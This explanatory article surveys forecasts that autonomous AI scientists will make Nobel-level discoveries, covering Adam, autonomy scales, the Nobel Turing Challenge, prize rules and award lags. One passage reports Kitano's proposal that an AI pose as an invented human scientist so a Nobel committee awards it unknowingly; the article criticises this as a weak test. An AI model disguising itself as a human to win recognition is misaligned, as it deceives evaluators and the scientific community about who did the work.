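# Forecasts of autonomous AI scientists making Nobel-level discoveries

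## What is an AI scientist, and what is a Nobel-level discovery?

An AI scientist is a computer system that forms hypotheses, plans and runs experiments or computations, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses, with some stated degree of autonomy. Small systems of this kind have existed since the 2000s. Over the past decade, researchers and the heads of AI companies have forecast that far more capable ones will make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2021) set the goal of developing such a system by 2050. In several newer forecasts, these discoveries are only a few years away.

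In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel left much of his fortune to reward people who had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind". Three of the five prizes in the will are for science: physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. There is none for mathematics or computer science. The will gives no test of importance beyond that phrase, so the people who award the prizes have had to find their own. In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, from October 2025, Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, says a discovery should be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further understanding. Whether it meets the last criterion usually becomes clear only after other scientists have built on it.

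A Nobel-level discovery is a finding comparable in importance to those that have won a science Nobel, whether or not it wins one itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) applies the same standard to the Challenge. Ross King, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, helps organise the Challenge and has been building AI scientists for more than twenty years.

### One turn of the research cycle

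Research is roughly a cycle of asking a question, forming a hypothesis, making a prediction, running an experiment, interpreting the results and revising the initial beliefs. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam, a laboratory robot that King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University commissioned at the end of 2005, completed the whole cycle.

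Adam studied baker's yeast. Yeast makes enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, from instructions in its genes. Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes but had never found the genes for them, and Adam tried to identify those genes. Its software found these enzymes by going through a logical model of yeast metabolism and listing the ones with no gene attached. Machines are good at finding such gaps, but people had built the model and decided that its gaps were worth filling.

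To form hypotheses, the software looked up genes that make a given enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for the closest matches. Each match led to one hypothesis, such as that the gene YER152C makes the enzyme with catalogue number 2.6.1.39. A system built today might also form hypotheses by reading papers.

The robot could not directly observe a gene making an enzyme, so the software used its model to deduce an effect that could be observed. If the gene makes the enzyme, a yeast strain without that gene should respond differently to a particular added nutrient. The experiment repeatedly compared this strain with normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient. Three robot arms moved plates between a freezer, liquid handlers, incubators and optical readers. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 of these experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

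In the interpretation step, the software used the cloudiness of each sample as a rough measure of growth. It fitted curves to the readings, extracted quantities such as the growth rate, and tested statistically whether the strains differed in the way the hypothesis required. In the revision step, the result went back into the model of yeast metabolism, and the next round of hypotheses could start from the revised model. This makes the cycle a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next without a person in between.

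Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses with high confidence. Researchers then verified three of the 12 by hand and found support for six more in the literature. One further conclusion was flawed. Adam's tests with 11 nutrients indicated that the gene YIL033C makes an enzyme called a glutaminase. But that gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam could not consider this explanation because its model had no way to represent regulation. Sparkes and colleagues leave open that the gene does both jobs. People had supplied this model beforehand, along with the type of question and the one type of experiment. While Adam ran, they had to supply only yeast strains and consumables.

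### Agents and verifiers

Adam used formal logic and worked in one narrow area of biology. Most of the systems behind today's forecasts run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. On its own, a language model answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software first gives the model a goal. The model then writes the next action, such as a search or some code to run, and the software carries it out and returns the result, repeating this for many steps.

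*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) puts this in a formula for an agent that works as a research assistant:

{a₀, …, a_T} ~ π(· | G, 𝒯)

Here a₀ to a_T are the actions, π is the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), G is the goal and 𝒯 is the set of tools. The goal is to the right of the bar, with the other inputs that somebody has to provide.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the common parts of scientific agents: retrieval of published papers, tools and code, several agents in different roles (one of them usually a critic), repeated refinement, and some form of memory. A minority of systems also control laboratory hardware.

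A verifier is anything that shows whether a system's answer is right, such as a proof checker, a simulation or a laboratory test. A critic agent is easy to mistake for a verifier, but it only gives a second opinion from another language model, which may miss the same errors. King does not accept that as sufficient and requires a claim to be tested against nature or formally proved.

Verifiers also differ greatly in speed. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant, a program that checks formally written proofs, takes seconds to either accept a proof or return a detailed list of errors. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical simulation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a new material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and a person then has to interpret the result. So an agent might correct itself thousands of times a day in mathematics but only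 a handful of times a year in materials science.

### Four kinds of system

The vocabulary in this area is a mess. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists "AI scientists", "co-scientists", "hypothesis machines" and "virtual scientific collaborators" as names for much the same multi-agent systems, all of which still operate under human supervision. King's survey separates four classes, and the distinctions are worth keeping even though the classes overlap:

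- A scientific assistant helps with one or more research activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction.
- An agentic system plans and carries out computational research over many steps. It may go from an idea to a finished report without ever touching the physical world.
- A self-driving laboratory picks, runs and analyses physical experiments within a fixed range of possibilities. Eve, Adam's successor, did this for early drug discovery, and a platform called A-Lab does it for inorganic materials.
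- An AI scientist joins up the whole cycle, including the hypotheses and their revision.

A self-driving laboratory can find the best temperature for a reaction without any hypothesis about why that temperature is best, but King's definition of an AI scientist requires such a hypothesis. King classifies The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that automates machine-learning research from idea to manuscript, as an agentic system despite its name. Of the well-known systems he compares, only Adam counts as an AI scientist. King built Adam, which is a reason for some caution about his classification, but the criterion itself seems reasonable.

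Bisht and colleagues use a looser term, "co-scientist", for a system that performs one or more tasks of discovery while people keep at least one of the essential ones: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results. They consider today's "AI scientists" to be co-scientists.

### How much of the work the machine does

King grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much people intervene.

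| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow autonomy | Links several tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research programme; repeatedly select, approve and pass on information |
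| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Picks and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a fixed question and experimental space | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions, within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
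| 5: open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, runs long programmes | Take no part in the discovery itself; set the overall purposes and the legal, ethical, safety and resource limits |

Adam fits level 3. King wants evaluators to assign levels using a record of who did what, rather than marketing, and to weigh each human intervention by its scientific importance. Replacing an empty reagent bottle barely counts against a system's autonomy, but a system can't claim high autonomy if an expert quietly supplies the decisive idea.

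A level of autonomy can be interpreted only if its scale is given. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a scheme for large shared research facilities, equates its level 5 with the self-driving laboratory and gives A-Lab as the example. On King's scale, a laboratory that searches a fixed space of experiments is at level 3. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) has four levels, based on the outermost feedback loop that an agent can reliably close without people, with control of the research agenda at the top.

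None of these scales measures importance. King says a level 3 system may find something important while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong results. He wants significance, capability, generality, scale, reliability and risk reported separately from autonomy. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the researchers behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, although it runs no experiments, revises no hypotheses, and was given both its problem and its data by people. Adam carried out the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment itself, but found only the genes for some yeast enzymes. So rising autonomy is weak evidence that a Nobel-level discovery is near, and a famous result is weak evidence that the system behind it was autonomous.

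### Three forecasts that sound alike

People run together three predictions about AI and the Nobel Prize, and they need quite different evidence.

The mildest forecast is that AI will help people make a prize-worthy discovery. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in an Oxford lecture that in April 2027 "a team of humans and an AI system" would make a discovery that later wins a Nobel. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, does not specify how much of the work the AI has to do. King told Robohub, a robotics news site, that in almost all fields a scientist who does not use AI will no longer be competitive. If he is right, nearly every future prize will go to a team that used AI for something, so Clark's forecast is almost trivial if any use of AI counts. It would be a substantive forecast if the AI had to contribute the decisive idea.

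A much stronger prediction is that an AI will make such a discovery alone. Sam Rodriques, the chief executive of the San Francisco research lab FutureHouse, expects AI to progress from assisting scientists to developing hypotheses from literature and data, and then to asking its own questions and performing its own experiments. He told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". A Nobel-level discovery by a human-AI team in 2027 would fulfil Clark's prediction but would not settle this one.

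Another prediction is that an AI will receive the prize itself. *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (Kitano, 2016) refers to this in its title, but its stated goal is a system whose discoveries are worthy of the prize. The present rules exclude machines, so whether an AI becomes a laureate depends on whether the rules change as well as on what it discovers.

Most of the disagreement is about the autonomous version, which depends on three assumptions that the assisted version doesn't need, because people can do what the AI can't.

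One is research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. King, who is otherwise optimistic, told Robohub that AI systems generate new ideas in constrained spaces, often better than people do, but "don't really have the big picture yet". Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, think the obstacle is partly conceptual, because someone has to work out what curiosity and scientific interest are before building either into a machine.

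Another is experimentation, since an autonomous system needs to act on the physical world and sometimes to invent a new way to do so. According to King's survey, existing systems select experiments from a small set that people defined in advance. Adam could select among growth experiments on yeast, but it had no way to determine that the problem required a microscope.

The remaining assumption is that the system, or the scientists around it, can establish which of its claims are true about as fast as it produces them. Hypotheses are now easy to generate, but King warns that a million agents generating them could create a bottleneck, because every physical test still takes instruments, samples and time.

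## What is the Nobel Turing Challenge?

The Nobel Turing Challenge is a research goal to build, by 2050, highly autonomous AI scientists that make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. It is not a contest with entries and a jury, and Kitano offers no prize in either of the articles that set it out. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) nevertheless described it as offering a prize for a machine.

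Kitano first proposed the idea in AI Magazine in 2016, when he was director of Sony Computer Science Laboratories in Tokyo. The original goal was narrower and had no deadline. He wanted a system that could make major discoveries in biomedical science, a field with large social benefits and far more data than its researchers could absorb. He had set a similar goal before, when he helped found RoboCup in 1997. This robot football tournament aims to field humanoid robots that can beat the reigning World Cup winners by 2050. The robots can't do this yet, but the work has had useful by-products. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, used technology from Cornell University's team in its warehouse robots, and rescue robots from one of the leagues searched the ruins of the World Trade Center.

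The proposal became a joint effort at a workshop in London in February 2020, and King dates the Challenge from that meeting. In his 2021 article, Kitano thanked King and the computer scientist Yolanda Gil for helping to start the Challenge. He also widened the goal beyond biomedicine and set a deadline of 2050, the same as RoboCup's, without giving a calculation to support it.

### A discovery test and an imitation test

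The name combines a Nobel test of what the system discovers with Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges text with it can't tell it from a person. In 2016, though, Kitano had contrasted his proposal with Turing's test because he wanted superhuman ability, not a good imitation of a human.

By 2021 Kitano had made imitating human scientists part of the plan, and he set two goals. The first is a system that makes discoveries autonomously and at scale. The second is a system that also chooses strategically what to study and can explain in publications why a discovery matters and how it reached it. He left open whether a machine that met both goals would pass the Feigenbaum test or would show a pattern of discoveries different from a human scientist's. The Feigenbaum test is a variant of the Turing test in which a machine has to pass for an expert in front of another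 expert.

Kitano puts the goal most bluntly in the slides *Creating the Engine of Scientific Discovery*, which still limit it to the prize in physiology or medicine. He imagines the committee giving the prize to the winner "without noticing it is an AI system". The 2021 article explains how this could happen using the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of bitcoin, who published a decisive idea online. People took it seriously, though nobody has ever knowingly met Nakamoto. A developer could similarly invent a scientist, with a researcher's identification number and a list of papers. Kitano would consider the Challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee watches for such confusion. In remarks reproduced by COINTURK FINANCE, he said that an internal rule to check whether a candidate is human "would be our win".

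This test is weak because a committee could adopt such a rule in response to language models writing convincing papers, without any machine having discovered anything. The two halves of the Challenge also conflict. Kitano hopes for an "alternative form" of science that human habits don't constrain, but a laboratory that tests millions of hypotheses would be easy to tell from a human scientist. King has since more or less dropped the imitation half and judges discoveries by whether they survive experiment, replication or proof.

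### Why search everything?

Kitano's case for the Challenge starts from what human scientists do badly. Kitano lists five problems in biomedicine:

- Researchers publish over a million papers a year, so nobody can see the whole of what is known. He calls this the information horizon.
- Papers leave things out. A typical sentence reports that one protein exports a complex of two others from the cell nucleus, without giving the destination or whether every form of the complex behaves this way. Readers fill such gaps by guesswork.
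- Doctors and biologists sort diseases and mutations into coarse categories that are easy to describe. For some rare diseases, almost 40 percent of initial diagnoses are wrong.
- Language itself biases reasoning, because words do not match biological reality very well.
- When a few reports contradict the majority, it is hard to know whether they are mistakes or the first sign of something new.

Kitano later added a social limit on human researchers. A precise model of a cell would require measuring nearly every interaction in it, and most of those measurements would not lead to a discovery that could sustain a career, which a machine does not need. In *When robots become researchers*, published by the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), he said that a person can do perhaps ten or twenty high-precision analyses a day, while a machine could do a thousand a day for three years.

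Few people would dispute this argument for more automation, but Kitano's next step is controversial. Scientists often ask him whether an AI could have the intuition to ask the right questions. He replies that asking the right question matters mainly because time and money are limited. With enough of both, a researcher could pursue any number of wrong questions and still make the discovery. A machine that could generate and test every logically possible hypothesis would need much less scientific intuition.

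Kitano also thinks that picking only the promising hypotheses can do harm. If the path to a great discovery runs through several dull ones, a scientist who always pursues whatever looks most valuable won't reach it. Kitano calls this the horizon problem, and one of his examples shows how an accident can get around it. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film. Shirakawa noticed, worked out how to make the film reliably, and went on with two colleagues to discover plastics that conduct electricity, which won them the 2000 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A machine that searched exhaustively would deliberately try concentrations a thousand times off the usual value.

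His evidence that brute force can beat judgement comes from games. Massive search succeeded in chess, although early AI researchers had believed that the game was too complex for brute force and that programs would need clever rules of thumb. In the board game Go, the program AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then explored beyond them. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, used no human games, and beat AlphaGo.

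### What would have to be true?

The Go comparison supports a different conclusion from Kitano's, because AlphaGo Zero still searched selectively. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and no computer could examine more than a tiny fraction of them. AlphaGo Zero used no human game records, but by playing against itself it learned which moves were worth examining, and so acquired something like taste of its own. This worked because every game ended quickly with a definite winner. Science seldom provides feedback that quick and clear, and Kitano himself names three differences from Go: the space of hypotheses is open-ended, scientific records are often inaccurate, and each test may need a slow and costly experiment.

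An exhaustive search works only if someone can list the hypotheses. Kitano would begin with a single form of hypothesis, the molecular mechanism behind a biological process, on the grounds that everything in biology comes down to molecules interacting. That makes the list finite, or at least orderly, but it rules out any discovery that needs a concept missing from the list. In King's words, "a scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent". Adam, for example, had no way to express the regulatory role of the yeast gene.

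Testing would also have to speed up faster than the list grows, and simple arithmetic suggests this will be hard. Yeast has roughly 6,000 genes. Genesis, the robot scientist that King's group is building to follow Adam and Eve, should eventually run 1,000 experimental cycles a day. If each cycle tested the effect of removing one pair of genes, the 18 million pairs would take about 49 years. The 36 billion triples would take nearly 100,000 years. A laboratory a thousand times faster would finish the pairs in 18 days but still need about a century for the triples. These figures cover only one organism under one set of conditions. Kitano expects the Challenge to need about ten times as many experiments as current practice, but going from pairs to triples multiplies the number by 2,000.

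Cheap tests also need to be reliable. If a laboratory tests a million hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and the test wrongly confirms one false hypothesis in a hundred, the laboratory ends up with about 10,000 false discoveries and at most 100 real ones. It then needs further experiments to tell them apart. Someone also has to recognize which of the real discoveries matter, and Kitano concedes that there is no rigorous way to estimate a discovery's significance.

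One of his own success stories shows how the problem is solved in practice. A robotic system found good conditions for growing retinal cells for medical use among 200 million possible combinations. It avoided trying every combination by using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment.

Kitano knows that resources are limited, and says that one of the most important research problems is how to sample the space of hypotheses. This leaves the weaker claim that machines should test many more hypotheses than people do, with less filtering by what people expect to matter. This claim is much easier to defend, and the horizon problem is a good reason for it. But it brings back the need for research taste, since something has to decide which hypotheses to sample. King openly wants selection, and proposes "virtual research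 councils", software that would divide laboratory time among competing projects according to expected information, importance and cost, suppress low-value proposals, and reserve some resources for speculative work.

### The roadmap and the people on it

Kitano's roadmap puts automation first and autonomy later. At the start, AI is a tool for isolated tasks such as classifying images. Systems like Adam and Eve then carry out complex work that people have laid out in detail. Next, laboratories connect and automate all their equipment, using software to control the flow of data and materials. Kitano thought this could go quickly at first, because an analysis had found that commercial robots could already perform 86 to 89 percent of the experimental protocols in 1,628 papers.

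In the next, semi-autonomous stage, people decide what to investigate and the machine works out how. "Find a way to turn this type of cell into that one" would be a hard but reasonable instruction, while "cure cancer" would be too abstract, at least at first. In the last stage the machine also decides what to investigate, though Kitano admitted that the mechanism for this was "yet to be seen". He expected the move from automated to autonomous systems to be among the hardest parts. At each stage the system has to be useful enough for human scientists to adopt it, or funding will stop. Kitano recognises that the institutions paying for an expensive machine will want it to work on their own problems, which makes unexpected discoveries less likely.

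The community around the Challenge is loose. After London, a third workshop met at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in July 2023, according to the university's *3rd Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*. Another group met near Stockholm that October. The meeting led to *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, a short statement by King, Kitano and colleagues. It affirms that the full automation of Nobel-worthy achievements is possible by 2050 and commits its four signatories to using AI in science for good. Speakers at the fourth workshop, in Tokyo in February 2024, included researchers in protein folding and laboratory robotics and a manga artist. An Indian-Japanese meeting followed in Tokyo in March 2025, according to SBI's *Bridging Excellence in AI Science*.

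These researchers have mostly built parts. Kitano and colleagues have Garuda, a platform that lets biomedical software, databases and devices work together. King's group has Genesis, which is meant to develop a causal model of yeast with thousands of components and improve it by experiment. In the abstract of a talk at OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*, King counted about a hundred robot scientists worldwide, using the term broadly to include self-driving laboratories. Most of them optimised a product instead of improving a theory, and had not been conclusively shown to be cheaper or faster than human scientists. The lack of conclusive evidence on cost and speed is a serious gap because the programme depends on cheap experiments. King expected Genesis to be a hundred times more efficient than conventional research once fully running.

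The organisers have also wanted to copy RoboCup's institutions. The schedule for the Stockholm meeting, from WASP (2024), a Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems, describes the community as splintered and proposes a federation modelled on RoboCup to share infrastructure, form teams and coordinate funding. But RoboCup also holds an annual tournament where anyone can see whether the robots have improved, and the Challenge has no comparable contest.

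### "Ahead of schedule"

In October 2025 King told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that the question was whether reaching the goal would take 50 years or 10. Fifty years would miss the 2050 deadline by 25 years, and 10 would beat it by 15. In August 2026 King wrote that progress toward the Challenge "is ahead of schedule".

King does not list reasons for this judgement, but comes closest to an argument in saying that the components of an AI scientist now all work to a substantial degree and mainly need to be integrated. Language models coordinate tools, learning algorithms choose informative experiments, robots carry them out, and agents analyse the results and revise their plans. Progress since 2021 gives this view some support. That year, Kitano could name only one system, in yeast genetics, that closed the loop between hypothesis and experiment. King's survey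 describes closed loops in materials science, protein engineering and catalysis, though several of these optimise a result without testing an explicit hypothesis.

Kitano's roadmap puts the stages in order but doesn't date them, so the claim that the Challenge is ahead of schedule amounts to one organiser's expectation that it will succeed before 2050. The same survey reports that present systems rarely invent experimental techniques or decide which problems are important. Those abilities belong to the last stage of the roadmap, and fast progress through the earlier stages may be weak evidence of progress towards them.

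The Stockholm agenda included a question from WASP about whether Nobel-quality work differs in kind from routine science. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science, which solves puzzles within an accepted framework, from the revolutions that replace the framework. If Nobel-quality work is different in kind, a machine could become excellent at routine science without getting any closer to the goal. If scientific ability lies on a continuum, as chess ability does, steady improvement should be enough. King now holds this second view. In practice, prizes have gone to both normal and revolutionary science, so a machine might reach the goal without starting a revolution.

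### Who judges, and how much help is allowed?

In his 2021 article, Kitano treats the Nobel Prize as a symbol and asks for a continuous flow of discoveries, some at Nobel level, without saying who would assess them. The organisers of the Stockholm meeting suggested an annual prize exclusively for AI systems, ideally based in Sweden and funded by a large company or a foundation. The Challenge would be met when the prize went to research recognised as equal to or better than Nobel-winning work. That would create a jury, but somebody would still have to make the comparison. More recently, King has proposed relying on independent experts and on what later scientists do with the result, along with further criteria such as replication and success on more than one problem.

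The amount of human help allowed is just as unsettled. The Stockholm Declaration refers to full automation. Kitano asks for a high degree of autonomy but allows human experts to serve as components of the system. He doubts that complete autonomy is achievable because the owner's intentions will always influence what the machine does. King requires a "clearly documented high autonomy level" but sets no minimum on the 0-to-5 scale.

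These differences could determine whether a real discovery counts. For example, a biologist might ask a machine for a way to turn skin cells into nerve cells, and the machine might devise the hypotheses, run the experiments and find a method worthy of a prize. This would count under the rule that Semafor reported, which requires the AI to oversee the project from hypothesis to data analysis. It would not meet Kitano's second goal, because the biologist chose the topic. For King, it would depend on whether the decisive idea was in the machine's hypotheses or already in the biologist's question.

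## Could an AI win a Nobel Prize, and how long would it wait?

Even if everyone involved in the Challenge agreed that a machine had met it, the machine would not become a laureate. Those who award the prizes must follow Nobel's will and the statutes of the Nobel Foundation, which manages the money. One phrase in the will seems to bar a machine outright, and the other rules would mostly make an award awkward.

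### "The person who"

Nobel left the physics prize to "the person who shall have made the most important discovery or invention" in the field, and he also wrote "the person" for chemistry and for physiology or medicine. In October 2024 the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb asked Heiner Linke, of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, whether a machine with superhuman intelligence could one day win. Linke replied that the language of the prize restricts it to humans. Loeb described the exchange, which took place at a discussion forum, in The Debrief's *Beyond Human Achievement* (2024). Linke's reply was not a committee ruling, but it is consistent with Nobel's wording.

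It seems less clear whether the bar is permanent, because the Foundation has interpreted other parts of the will generously. Nobel wanted to reward work from "the preceding year", but the statutes also allow older work whose significance has only recently become apparent. He wrote of one person in each science, but the statutes allow three. Reading "person" to include a computer program would be a bigger leap, partly because a program is not a person in law. Cristianini (2024), in *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, names legal personhood as one of the remaining challenges.

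The Foundation's board can adopt an amendment only if it wins three of the five votes held by the four institutions that award the prizes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which is responsible for physics and chemistry, has two votes and the others have one each, so the Academy would need the support of only one other institution. But the statutes commit the Foundation to observing the will, so reformers would probably have to argue that they were interpreting Nobel's word rather than replacing it.

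A company is a more realistic candidate. Scientific American's article on AI and the Nobel lists organisations and institutions among those eligible, but under the statutes each awarding institution decides whether its own prize may go to "an institution or association". The Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet decides for medicine, and the Academy decides for physics and chemistry. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* contain no rule on the matter. Organisations have often won the Peace Prize, but the science prizes have only ever gone to individuals. The Academy could apparently give the chemistry prize to Google DeepMind without anyone amending the Foundation's statutes. The company would then be the laureate, and its program would count only as a tool used in the research.

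The practical obstacles are smaller:

| Rule | Consequence for a machine's discovery |
|---|---|
| At most three people can share a prize, for at most two works | The committee would have to choose among everyone who built, trained and ran the system |
| A qualified person has to nominate the candidate in writing, and personal applications do not count | The machine could not put itself forward |
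| Nobody can win for work by a person who has since died | Human collaborators have to outlive the wait; the rule has no obvious meaning for a model that its maker has withdrawn |
| Laureates should lecture on their work "whenever this is possible" | A machine could give the lecture, or the Foundation could do without it |
| Laureates have to cash the cheque before 1 October of the following year | A machine without a bank account would forfeit the money |

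The last two rules would not expose the kind of fictitious scientist that Kitano imagines, because it could skip the lecture and leave the cheque uncollected, and the Foundation would keep the money. Nomination is not much of a barrier either, because past laureates in physics and chemistry may nominate candidates for both prizes. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who won for AlphaFold, can now do so.

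John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who has studied the prizes, suggests in Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* that the limit of three winners may affect which research gets recognised, because a committee can't always find three people responsible for a result. The 2026 physics prize shows one way around this. It went entirely to Francis Halzen, although an international team built the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice with light sensors in it. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), the committee's chair, Mark Pearce, praises Halzen's tenacity and scientific vision in leading the team. A committee faced with an AI's discovery could likewise pick whoever ran the project. Loeb expects something like this, and thinks the Nobel will lose prestige as it turns into a "management recognition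 award".

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so a machine's proof, however important, would qualify only if it were also a discovery in physics, chemistry, or medicine. The boundary between mathematics and these sciences is somewhat flexible. Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024) explains that John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 physics prize for artificial neural networks, which they had developed using concepts from physics.

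### Where the wait comes from

The Nobel statutes require that "experience or expert scrutiny" establish a work's outstanding importance, so on paper a panel of experts could approve a discovery from last year. The statutes don't require a discovery to stand the test of time, although people often say it must.

The committees are more cautious than the statutes require. The 2025 prize for metal–organic frameworks, porous materials that can capture gases, recognized work that began in 1989. Explaining the prize in Lundagård's *Inside the Nobel Decision* (2025), Linke, by then chair of the chemistry committee, said, "We need to make sure that the impact is really there." He added that it takes even longer to find out whether the applications are real.

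The award lag is the number of years between a discovery and its prize. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, worked it out for the science prizes since 1901 by finding the year in which each laureate published the winning work. A straight line described the data badly because the lag had grown faster in later decades, so they fitted an exponential:

Δ(t) = c · exp(αt)

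Here Δ(t) is the lag for a prize awarded in year t, c is a constant and α is the yearly growth rate. The lag doubles every ln 2/α years, which is about 58 years in physics (α = 0.012) and about 87 years in chemistry and in medicine (α = 0.008 for both).

| | Physics | Chemistry | Physiology or medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate α, per year | 0.012 ± 0.002 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.008 ± 0.001 |
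| Doubling time | 58 years | 87 years | 87 years |
| Prizes within 10 years of the discovery, before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Prizes within 10 years, after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Prizes after more than 20 years, before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| Prizes after more than 20 years, after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

The doubling times are rough, because the error margins on α allow 50 to 69 years in physics and 69 to 116 in chemistry. The shift in the percentages is harder to dispute. Before 1940, most physics laureates won within a decade of their discovery, but after 1985 most waited more than 20 years.

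The lag has remained long since that study. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, from 2023, puts the average for the preceding decade at 30 years in chemistry, 26 in medicine, and somewhere in between in physics.

How long an AI would wait depends partly on why waits for the prize have grown. Becattini and colleagues suspect that groundbreaking discoveries have become rarer, at least in fundamental science, so committees have to look further into the past. If they are right, a real breakthrough by an AI would stand out and might win quickly, as the discovery of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, did.

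The alternative explanation for the lag is a backlog. Each of the three science prizes can honour at most two works, so no more than six can win in a year. If scientists make more than six discoveries of that quality annually, a queue builds up. Becattini and colleagues consider this less likely, because they would then expect to see more advances on the scale of relativity. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, lists it among the possible reasons in the Scientific American article on the lag. If there is a backlog, AI systems that made 60 Nobel-level discoveries a year would lengthen the wait by adding at least 54 to the queue every year.

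Some of the lag is the time needed to confirm an idea. In 1964, Peter Higgs and François Englert published the theory that led to the Higgs boson. Physicists at CERN found the particle in 2012, and the two theorists won the prize in 2013, 49 years after the theory but only one year after the detection. Halzen sketched his detector in 1988, and IceCube made its first detections of high-energy neutrinos in 2013, according to *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026). His prize came 38 years after the sketch and 13 years after the detections. An AI that produced only theories might write them very fast but still wait decades for someone to build the instruments to test them.

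### Could the prize come by 2050?

If an AI's discovery has to win an actual prize by 2050, the Challenge's deadline, it must have been made by about 2020 in chemistry, where the lag is 30 years, or by about 2024 in medicine, where the lag is 26 years. If the lags keep growing from 2023 at the rate that Becattini and colleagues found, they will reach about 37 and 32 years by 2050, and the dates move back to 2013 and 2018. An AI scientist that does its best work in the 2030s would therefore miss the deadline unless its prize came unusually fast.

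Santo Fortunato, who worked on the 2014 study, said in Scientific American that the growth in the gap between discovery and prize "has to stop at some point." If it continued, the average age of new laureates in physics and chemistry would pass life expectancy by the end of the century, and the ban on posthumous awards would exclude many candidates. The one recent exception to that ban was accidental, because the committee did not know that Ralph Steinman had died three days before it announced the 2011 medicine prize.

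Waits also vary widely around the average. Based on prizes awarded after 1985, a discovery made in 2030 that eventually wins would have a 40 to 51 percent chance of winning by 2050, depending on the field. For one made in 2040, the chance would be 9 to 18 percent. Both estimates are probably too high, because they count only discoveries that have already won and leave out those that will win later.

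AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020 and brought its makers the Nobel Prize in 2024. Four years is extremely quick by modern standards. The gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9, which Scientific American gives as an example of fast recognition, took eight years.

At a meeting of laureates in Lindau, Linke gave some reasons for AlphaFold's success (Mihai, 2026, *AI Is Changing Science*). DeepMind had published the system so that others could inspect and reproduce it, the training data came from a public databank that scientists curate, and researchers could verify the predictions. The problem's fame must also have helped. The Academy's announcement, reproduced in India Education Diary's *Nobel Prize in chemistry* (2024), describes protein structure prediction as a 50-year-old problem, so chemists could quickly see why a solution mattered. Hopfield and Hinton, whose prize the Academy announced a day earlier,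 had waited about 40 years.

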